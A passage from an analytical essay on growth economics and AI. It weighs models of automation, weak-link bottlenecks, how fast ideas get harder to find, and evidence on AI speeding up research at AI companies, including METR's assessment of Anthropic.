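Here h and m are the percentage gains in the productivity of people and machines from 1% more ideas, and α is capital's long-run share of income. The last fraction appears because some of the extra output is invested in more machines. The first term, λ/β, is one-third in this model. If 1% more ideas raised the productivity of both people and machines by 1%, and machines did none of the work, Φ would be one-third and income per person would grow at half the rate of population.

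For the US private business sector, h is 0.5, m is 4.13 and α is 0.36, and Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95. Φ passes 1 if capital's share exceeds 0.38, and the actual share in 2023 was 0.42 according to the same draft. They also take their 0.36 from a formula that gives 0.41 with the values printed beside it, which would raise Φ to 1.13. One of the printed values is probably wrong, since the share settles at around 0.36 in the simulations. But 0.95 is weak evidence that growth follows population, because a small correction to one parameter is enough to change the answer to "growth explodes".

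Jones and Tonetti also offer a shortcut that connects Φ to measured quantities:

Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + θ/(1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

They put people's improvement at 0.5% a year, which they say they chose by introspection, and output growth at 3%.

| θ, tasks automated per year | σ | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85%, half of ChatGPT's estimate | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 1.7%, private business | 0.2 | 0.88 |
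| 1.7%, private business | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| 1.7%, private business | 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 4%, computer industry | 0.3 | 2.07 |

On this evidence the past pace of automation could have been on either side of the line.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate the US economy from 2020 under two assumptions about AI. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

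| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| In the end | rises slowly towards 19% | infinite income shortly before 2060 |

Growth accelerates in both cases. In the private business case, the effect is hard to notice for a long time, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Some of even this small acceleration comes from a separate assumption that a 0.6% a year drag on productivity, which is needed for the model to match the past, fades away in the future.

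In the computer case, Φ is far above 1, but the explosion still takes about forty years. A simpler equation without weak links would reach infinity in 23 years. The simulation starts in 2020 with 4.2% growth, which did not happen, so 2060 stands for forty years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers. Later versions are a little faster. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives 13% growth in 2040 for this case, by then called "Moore's Law Everywhere". For the private business case, he gives a gain of 15% by 2060.

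Both simulations also have a version in which 3% of tasks always need a person. Jones and Tonetti suggest these might be helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, or running a kindergarten class. Growth rises at first, as in the other versions. Then automated work becomes so cheap that it makes up very little of total spending. However much the number or quality of machines grows, growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at the remaining 3%.

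In a version with full automation, growth explodes instead, but in the private business case the paths look the same for the first 75 years. Growth figures from the next few decades would therefore not show whether the last few tasks will hold growth back.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a theoretical paper on the limits of automation, defines a bottleneck as a task that must grow without limit, or become ever more valuable at the margin, for output to grow without limit. If the supply of computing power stops growing, people keep doing bottleneck tasks that take too much computing to automate. If computing power grows forever, people keep this work only if some essential physical task would need infinite computing to automate. Few tasks, if any, seem to meet that condition. A task can be impractical to automate for a long time, though, and Jones points out that self-driving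 cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the first successful desert races.

### Bottlenecks inside research

Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. This assumption matters more for innovation than anything else in the model. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones and a co-author of the 2019 paper with Aghion, considers research separately in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The effect could differ widely between fields. Software design is largely done on a computer, while a new cancer treatment has to be tested in patients, and researchers have to wait to see whether the patients recover.

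The house-building equation shows how the three interact. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that people go on doing the remaining tasks as before.

| Share of research costs in tasks that AI does | AI is 10 times as productive as people | AI is 1,000 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | research output × 1.8 | × 2.0 |
| 80% | × 3.6 | × 5.0 |
| 95% | × 6.9 | × 19.6 |

Benjamin Jones calls the extra progress from making AI more intelligent the "marginal returns to intelligence." When AI does half of the work, making it a hundred times better raises research output by about a tenth. When AI does 95% of the work, the same improvement nearly triples output. A superhuman AI confined to half of research would therefore be much less useful than a good one that could do nearly all of it. The stock of ideas also grows less than research output does. With β at 3.1, five times as much research effort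 eventually makes the stock of ideas about 1.7 times as large.

Charles Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The example describes the past well but is a less reliable guide to the future, because choosing a hypothesis is also cognitive work, which AI may learn to do. Experiments that take time are a stronger candidate for a lasting weak link, since more intelligence does not make cells divide faster.

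### Can automation outrun the weak links?

Davidson and colleagues' result still holds with weak links if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. As machine work becomes plentiful, the tasks already automated shrink as a share of spending and contribute less to growth. But each newly automated task adds to the machines' share and leaves people to concentrate on fewer tasks. Fast enough automation therefore keeps the machines' share from falling and the feedback from weakening.

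The shortcut for Φ implies that, with σ at 0.3, growth accelerates without limit if machines take over more than roughly 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year. Even if σ were zero, so that no task could make up for any other, the required rate would be only about 2.5%. By ChatGPT's estimates, the annual rate has been 1.7% in private business, 3.2% in the software industry and 4.2% in the computer industry. Weak links alone are therefore a poor argument that growth can never accelerate. But the rate would have to hold until almost nothing was left for people to do, and the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate.

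Weak links are a much better argument that acceleration will be slow. Davidson and colleagues get a singularity within six years when σ is 1, while Jones and Tonetti's fast case takes forty years. Part of the gap comes from β rather than σ, because Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas with a β of 3 and don't give software and chips their own, lower values.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises this as one of several objections to the January draft. He notes that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, whose parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Because the model has a single stock of ideas, it cannot represent AI that improves AI. He also doubts that λ and β will keep their historical values, since AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. This is plausible, but he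 acknowledges that he has only anecdotes for it so far.

He also objects that every idea in the model improves all tasks at once, while companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models machines that improve by learning from data, supports part of this. In its model, when tasks are poor substitutes for each other, more capital flows to the tasks with the least data and automation keeps spreading. This spread outweighs the cost disease, so capital's share of income rises. Still, incentives alone have had mixed results. For a century, the pay of nurses, teachers and builders has given inventors a reason to automate their work, and the past automation rates that Jones and Tonetti use already include whatever inventors achieved in response.

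Coey's strongest point is that labour in the model could include a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, like any other equipment. The main limit on growth in the model is that human labour grows slowly. If digital workers could do the tasks that are now weak links, that limit would be removed. He quotes the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model, but doesn't build one.

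The blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts the equations but disputes the timing. In a July 2026 post he expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. He predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and he thinks Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the change. Almost all of the disagreement comes from his robot forecast, which mainly assumes that the rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. That is a large extrapolation, and even capable robots would take time to build and put to work. If he is right about the robots, though, the slow simulations are calibrated to conditions that will soon change.

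### Does a σ of 0.3 apply to machines that can do anything?

Jones and Tonetti get their σ of 0.3 from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. A 2022 survey by Gechert and colleagues found an average of 0.3, while Oberfield and Raval found values between 0.5 and 0.7 in 2021, and Young found 0.4 to 0.5 in 2025. These estimates are all below 1, and they measure substitution between capital and labour, which includes giving machines new tasks, so σ between fixed tasks should be lower still. This argument supports a value well below 1 better than it supports 0.3 in particular. According to Bayesian Investor, a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper uses 0.2. The GATE model's default was about 0.6, and at that value unlimited cognitive work would add over 80% to GDP instead of 19%.

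The falling income share of computers is better evidence because it covers an enormous change in quantity. Most of the studies look at ordinary changes in wages and prices, and nobody knows whether σ stays the same when one input becomes a million times more plentiful. Computing power did become millions of times more plentiful and computers spread to more and more tasks, yet their share of income fell. The figures were published in December 2024, however, so they miss most of the spending on AI data centres.

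Neither kind of evidence comes from machines that can do any task. A tractor does the ploughman's job but not the rest of the farm's work, so the studies are a good guide to partial automation, where machines do some jobs and people must do the others. Jones and Tonetti themselves treat machines and people as perfect substitutes within a single task. If machines could do every task, σ would be just as low, because a house would still need both design and construction. But people would no longer be the scarce input to either.

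Bayesian Investor goes too far in concluding that σ "ceases to matter" at that point. He expects new weak links such as energy, and if σ is low, a shortage of energy would be as damaging as a shortage of workers was. The link to population would change, however, because the supply of power stations depends on investment and materials, and with robots to build them it would not depend on births.

People might also want humans to keep doing some work that machines could do. If parents insisted on human kindergarten teachers, the cost disease would push more and more spending towards them, and measured GDP growth could sink towards 0.5% while factories and laboratories multiplied. Bayesian Investor replies that industry can expand without such tasks. Chips, robots and research could then grow explosively, and the stock of useful ideas would have outgrown the population even if GDP statistics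 barely reflected it.

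## Do ideas get harder to find too quickly for machines to keep up?

Even with no weak links, machine researchers would have to cope with ideas getting harder to find. As with Good's machine, AI that does all the research in one field on a fixed set of computers makes faster and faster progress only if β is below 1 (with λ at 1). Most people in this debate accept that condition but disagree about β, largely because it is hard to measure.

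If research effort rises tenfold and stays there, the stock of ideas ends up 10^(1/β) times as large as it would otherwise have been, so small differences in β matter a great deal.

| β | Stock of ideas after a tenfold rise in effort | Extra effort for each doubling of the stock, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (computer chips) | 100,000 times as large | 15% more |
| 1 | 10 times | twice as much |
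| 3.1 (US economy) | 2.1 times | 8.6 times as much |

If the improved machines do the next round of research, the outcome depends on β. With β at 3.1, a tenfold rise in research effort makes the machines 2.1 times as good, so the next round has only 2.1 times the effort. That round improves the machines by a factor of 1.27 and the one after by 1.08, so the gains shrink toward zero. With β at 1, every round multiplies research effort by ten. With β at 0.2, the first round alone would multiply it by 100,000, though better chip designs add research effort only once somebody builds the chips.

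### How Bloom and colleagues measured it

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as idea growth divided by research effort. If β were zero, this ratio would stay constant. They calculated it for the whole economy and for several narrower fields, each with its own measure of ideas, and found it falling almost everywhere.

For chips, ideas are measured by the number of transistors, which has doubled about every two years, growing roughly 35% a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise over the 43 years to 2014 is 6.7% a year. On a steady path with λ at 1, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of ideas, so here it is 6.7 ÷ 35, or 0.19.

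For crops, the measure is yield. According to Clancy's summary, research effort on corn and soybeans rose more than 20-fold if it includes only breeding and engineering better plants, and 6-fold if it also includes work on pesticides and fertilisers. Yields grew no faster. For corn, Bloom and colleagues get a β of 7.2 with the narrow definition of research and 4.5 with the broad one, so the estimate depends heavily on the definition even when output is easy to measure.

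For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses the years of life that better treatment saves per 100,000 people. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight such years, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. The measure is crude, since people also live longer because they smoke less, but the fall is very large.

Research productivity has halved about every 13 years in the whole economy and about every ten years in chips. Measured over time, then, ideas have been getting harder to find faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have by far the lowest β.

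### Why chips and the economy differ so much

This is because β measures difficulty per unit of progress rather than per year. Transistor counts doubled more than 20 times in those 43 years, and each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the one before. At 1.5% a year, the economy's TFP takes about 46 years to double. Research effort grew at broadly similar rates in the two cases, so the gap in β comes almost entirely from how much progress that effort produced.

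Part of that gap probably reflects how TFP is calculated. It averages chipmaking with nursing, teaching and construction, and the cost disease keeps shifting its weight towards sectors where productivity grows slowly.

The choice of units also matters. A chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily twice as useful. If usefulness rose only with the square root of the transistor count, measured idea growth would be half as fast and β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. Both values are valid for their own units. For a loop in which machines do the research, though, the useful unit is research work, so doubling the stock of ideas should mean that the same budget buys twice as much research.

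Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) attempt this conversion for chips in a rough note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* They start from five doublings of chip performance per doubling of research effort (β = 0.2). People's thinking makes up perhaps 60% of what goes into chip research, which lowers the figure to three doublings (β = 0.33). Better chips also allow larger and more capable models, which might double it to six (β = 0.17). They then lower it to about four (β = 0.25) because the easy gains are running out. All these values of β are well below 1, so the case for chips is fairly robust until the present kind of chip reaches its physical limits. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that better chip technology alone would accelerate AI progress at about 65%, and the chance for software alone at about 50%.

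### Are ideas really the problem?

The 3.1 figure for the whole economy is based on treating slow TFP growth as slow idea growth, but TFP reflects more than ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of every US firm over 45 years and looked separately at how research turns into patents and how patents turn into growth.

Patents per unit of research went up. A 1% rise in a firm's research still brought at least as large a percentage rise in patents as it used to, and firms whose patents grew faster also raised output per worker faster, by about as much as in earlier decades. But the part of productivity growth that patents do not explain fell. On this evidence, research works about as well as it used to, and something else has been holding productivity back. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine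 Asterisk, similarly suggests that ideas might just be harder to sell.

Firms can file more patents for the same amount of invention, which would raise patents per unit of research without any increase in ideas. If that had happened, the link between patents and productivity should have weakened, but Fort and colleagues find it fairly steady. This is decent evidence that it hasn't happened, though it doesn't cover ideas that nobody patents.

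Suppose they are right, and some drag unrelated to research has been taking one percentage point a year off TFP growth. Ideas would then have grown by 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%. With effort growing by 4.3%, β would be 4.3 ÷ 2.5, or 1.7, which is still above 1, so a loop confined to research would slow down. But the threshold for the wider loop, in which machines work in both research and production, would be much lower. With all research automated and σ at 1, machines' share of production would have to pass 0.42 instead of 0.68, and it is already between a third and 0.4.

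The one-point drag is only an illustration, and the same finding also has a discouraging side. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, applies it to the hope that AI will do the work of many researchers. If Bloom and colleagues are right, each researcher achieves less than before, and the remedy is more researchers, human or machine. If Fort and colleagues are right, extra researchers would find plenty of ideas, but whatever is holding growth back would remain.

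### Estimates for software

Fort and colleagues' challenge applies to the economy as a whole. It doesn't much affect estimates for software, which use direct measures of performance. A loop could start soonest in software because it needs no new factories. The software estimates invert Bloom and colleagues' method, dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. This gives λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when effort doubles, and a value above 1 means acceleration.

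Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made such estimates for several kinds of software in 2024. In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill added an estimate for language models and a new one for computer vision. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists several of these estimates alongside a new one for the cost of running AI models. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give the rest.

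| Software | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | β if λ is 1 | Range for β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.9–1.9 |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.9 | 0.4–2.2 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan | 1.1 | 0.9 | |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.8 | 0.5–1.4 |
| Computer vision (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho) | 1.4 | 0.7 | |
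| Language models | 1.89 | 0.5 | 0.3–0.9 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 0.3 | |

Most central estimates are below 1, and most of the ranges include 1. Chess is the only field here with a central estimate above 1, and its measurement is probably the cleanest, because anyone can play an old program against a new one on the same computer. Language models, the field that matters most, have the only range entirely below 1, but separating the effects of better software and bigger computers is much harder there than in chess.

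### Why the estimates for AI are fragile

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that research effort at AI companies has tripled every year, because staff and computing power have both grown at about that pace. They also assume that algorithms have become three times as efficient every year, which makes β equal to 1. Their own list of published estimates of algorithmic progress shows that β is sensitive to this second assumption. Here are all of those estimates, with research effort still tripling every year.

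| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | β |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining small models | 1.5 times | 2.7 |
| Pretraining the largest models | 2.5 times | 1.2 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of model development | 3.5 times | 0.9 |
| All of model development, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 0.5 |

Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Rapid improvement in the later stages may explain some of the difference between the rows. Still, under the same assumption about effort, β ranges from 2.7, where the loop dies out quickly, to 0.5, where it runs away.

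The estimate of research effort is uncertain as well. Researchers and computing power grew together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gains. In 2024, about 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of its products. As long as the number of researchers and the amount of computing both triple every year, effort triples whatever their relative contributions. Those contributions matter once AI increases the amount of thinking while the computing for experiments stays the same. If computing accounts for half the contribution, ten times as much thinking raises research effort only by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), and a β that looked safely low no longer guarantees that machines can keep up.

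Algorithmic progress is also hard to observe, so researchers calculate it as a leftover, as Solow did for technology. They take the gain in a model's capability, subtract what the extra computing would have produced anyway, and credit the rest to better algorithms. This works only if better algorithms help equally at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues showed in 2025 that recent algorithms have mostly helped large models, which explains the gap between the first two rows of the table.

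Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If both are 10, capability is 100. If both rise to 100, capability is 10,000. Someone who assumed that capability equals A × T would divide capability by computing power, find that the result had risen from 10 to 100, and credit algorithms with a tenfold gain. But with the better algorithms and the original computing power of 10, capability is still only 100. If capability worked this way, automated researchers with a fixed stock of computers could invent much better algorithms and gain nothing from them until they had more chips.

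Reality is surely less extreme. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because computing power was growing so fast. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for a different kind of algorithm, and nobody knows how many of those there are to find.

These doubts also affect any estimate of whether a runaway loop has already begun. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into one number. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI makes them four times as productive. Even if that is true,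 it is a gain of only 9% per point. But the 15% threshold assumes a β of 1 and falls in proportion to it. With the language-model estimate of 0.53, the threshold is 8%, so 9% would be just enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they are probably right that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but this is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

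### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

All of these estimates treat the machines' research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, objects that by this logic some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Adding more copies of a mediocre AI has the same limitation. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model in which AI only gets cheaper to run describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Ord regards such a model as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

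Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research work that a computer does on tasks AI can already handle, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can handle. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, as in any weak-links model. Improving only capability spreads the same computers over more tasks. If a laboratory has 100 people and computers that do the work of another 300, research effort can't exceed the work of 400 people until each computer does more, however many new kinds of task AI learns to handle.

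Tadepalli estimates that doubling research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the loop going. The estimated return for capability is 3.45, well above the required 1, though its range runs from 0.6 to 8.2. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. The 49% reflects how widely the published estimates vary and is not a forecast. The model also leaves out any shortage of computers for training and experiments.

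An "apple-picking" model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, from earlier in 2026, gives capability a bigger role. It treats ideas as apples hanging at different heights, and an AI can reach only up to a certain height. AI labour is plentiful in the model, so it quickly picks the apples within reach, and adding more AIs of the same capability then yields nothing. AI research has already used up some of its easier ideas, such as removing duplicated text from training data, which can be done only once. Some parts of a system also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, a piece of code that runs at half its best possible speed can become only twice as fast.

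If research works like this, β varies over time. It would look low while easy ideas remained, then rise sharply until a more capable AI could find harder ones. An estimate of β from a period of rapid gains, such as the past few years in language models, would then be too optimistic about what a single generation of AI could do, though it might still hold for a series of increasingly capable generations.

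Ord raises a different limit, which applies even when β is safely below 1. In the example of Good's machine with β at 0.5, where the first doubling takes a year, the twentieth would take about half a day. But designing, training and testing a new AI takes some minimum time. Once that time can't shrink any further, each round might still improve AI by more than the last, so growth could stay faster than exponential, but it could no longer reach infinity at a fixed date. A low β therefore supports a forecast of accelerating progress much better than a forecast of a singularity.

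### The measurement that would settle it

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software alone could set off an explosion, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together. When the simulations are ranked by their rate of efficiency progress, an explosion happens in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

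The most relevant existing estimate is that AI becomes about 3.2 times as efficient each year, based on the fall in computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Taken alone, that would put β at about 0.7. But the estimate comes from a small set of publicly available models over a short period, so Tadepalli averages it with three estimates based on training and gets 2.5 times a year and a β of 0.9. The plausible range for the yearly efficiency gain is 1.5 to 7.5 times.

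Better measurements of efficiency would not be enough without knowing how much research, and what kind, produced the gains. The decisive experiment would give some teams many more researchers than others, hold the computing power for experiments fixed, and measure how much faster their software improved. Cunningham and colleagues propose something close to this, with randomly chosen teams. They concede that it would be expensive and suggest using AI researchers in place of people, or just asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both.

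OpenAI may already have run a rough version of this experiment by accident. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If β is low, its algorithms should have started to improve much faster soon afterwards. Checking that would require knowing the size of that share and the pace of algorithmic progress inside the company, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how any AI company divides its research spending.

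## How much of research can machines do?

Company secrecy also makes it hard to know how much research AI already does. Growth models need this share, f, for each field rather than for research as a whole, because ideas get harder to find much faster in some fields than in others. In the condition that Davidson and colleagues derived, automating 30% of chip research would give a return of 1.5, enough to cross the threshold on its own, while automating 30% of research outside computing would give only 0.16.

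Small differences in f also matter more as f approaches 100%. With σ at 0.5, the formula for partly automated research limits the increase in research effort to 100-fold when f is 90% and 10,000-fold when f is 99%.

Research in most fields involves choosing a question, reasoning towards an answer, writing code or building equipment, running experiments and checking the result. AI can now help with reasoning and coding in nearly every field, but how much of the whole process it can do depends largely on how easy the results are to check. When checking is easy, a machine can try thousands of answers and keep the one that works. Developers can also train AI on such tasks, because they can score every attempt.

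### Mathematics

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written out in enough detail. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, grows with their size. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, and decades of work had brought the exponent from 3 down to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In October OpenAI had published a method that reaches 9/4, and outside researchers have since re-proved that result. The November paper proves that no method can do better, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Andreas Maier covers the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not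 2* (2026).

On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the main result also has a proof in Lean.

AI can now take some of the hardest problems in mathematics from a clear statement to a checked proof, but how much of everyday mathematics it does is much less clear. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI. That contribution could be anything from a literature search to the entire proof. Assuming AI did no work in the other papers, its share of the total would be 5% if it did a tenth of the work in these papers and 50% if it did all of it.

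People had also posed both of the famous problems decades earlier, so neither result shows that AI can choose good questions. Still, mathematics is the strongest support for the view that machines can replace researchers, because AI has done the part that used to need the rarest talent. AI's success there has little direct effect on the growth condition, though, because mathematics is a tiny part of the world's research.

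### AI research

AI research matters more for growth than other research because it improves the machines that do research. Nearly all of it happens on computers, but testing an idea can take a lot of computing power.

The best evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause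 this.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. But estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. The evidence that progress has sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has doubled.

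The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace, could explain the public models alone. The unreleased models that METR studied make that explanation hard to defend. He also thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs its own successors without people, less than a year away. The extrapolation is very uncertain because it rests on about a year of accelerated progress at one company.

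Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

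Much of METR's evidence comes from well-specified tasks with clear answers, where machines do best. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, accelerate but the broad abilities that most of the economy needs do not. METR's results are compatible with AI improving ever faster at anything a computer can score while its judgement in messier work improves at the old pace.

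METR's estimate also doesn't measure f, because Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In the ideas production function, AI has mostly raised B, the productivity of each researcher, and has added much less to R, the number of researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a similar account, in which the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI but has no system that could develop its own successor alone.

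On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, and Anthropic said it had relied on expectations and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already met the threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Anthropic's announcement is mainly a forecast by people who know the unreleased models well, so it adds little to METR's measurements.

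### Which parts of AI research machines can do

Cunningham and colleagues collect evidence on how well AI does several parts of research. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than people about what to do next in a research project 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Another study found that reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with human ones. Models generally beat people on optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. But the models often fail at complex debugging, and researchers who let AI attempt whole projects alone found weaknesses in its judgement and execution.

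These results fit together if AI does individual tasks much better than whole projects. Suppose a project has five steps and AI gets each one right 90% of the time. It then gets all five right only 59% of the time, unless somebody catches the mistakes. Machines could therefore do most of the steps in a field while nearly every project still needed a person.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help more where results are easier to check, even within AI research. An engineer can quickly time a change that reduces the computing a model needs to run, but may have to train a large model to find out whether a new architecture is better. They expect this difference to cause spurts of growth. For example, if a model's computing is split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the total falls only by about half. METR's doubling could be partly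 such a spurt, though METR saw no sign of one ending.

### Why individual gains exceed the overall gain

Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The reported 12-fold gain seems hard to reconcile with progress that is only twice as fast.

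Part of the gap comes from the difference between speed and value. METR (2026) explained in a May survey that people with AI do tasks that it makes quick but that would not have been worth doing without it. If a researcher produces ten charts in the time one used to take, but needed only two, the gain in speed is much larger than the gain in useful work. METR therefore asked technical workers about value, and they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

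Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) listed reasons why research may not have grown as much. AI's code may be wordier, or people may use AI to write low-stakes code they would never have written before, worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code. Suppose an engineer writes the same valuable code as before, plus seven times as many lines that are each worth a tenth as much. Output rises eightfold, but its value rises only 1.7-fold. One version of METR's calculation, which allows for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than other code, gives a gain of between 2.33 and 2.66 times.

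Progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't increase just because researchers become more productive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If companies spend their money well, people's work has a weight of about a third in research effort. With σ at 1, a twelvefold gain in people's productivity would multiply research effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. With σ at 0.5, it would multiply research effort by only 1.4. METR's estimate of a doubling and the staff's reports could therefore both be accurate. The comparison is rough, because the twelvefold gain is relative to having no AI at all, and Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025.

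### Sciences that need experiments

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group published *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al.), a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half of them used it every day.

If scientists who work 40 hours a week each save seven and spend them on more research, the effect is like having 21% more scientists. With β at 3.1, a permanent 21% rise in research effort would eventually make the stock of ideas about 6% larger. This gain is useful but far smaller than the one METR found at Anthropic. The seven hours saved are self-reported, and two of the three organisations behind the survey belong to a company that sells AI.

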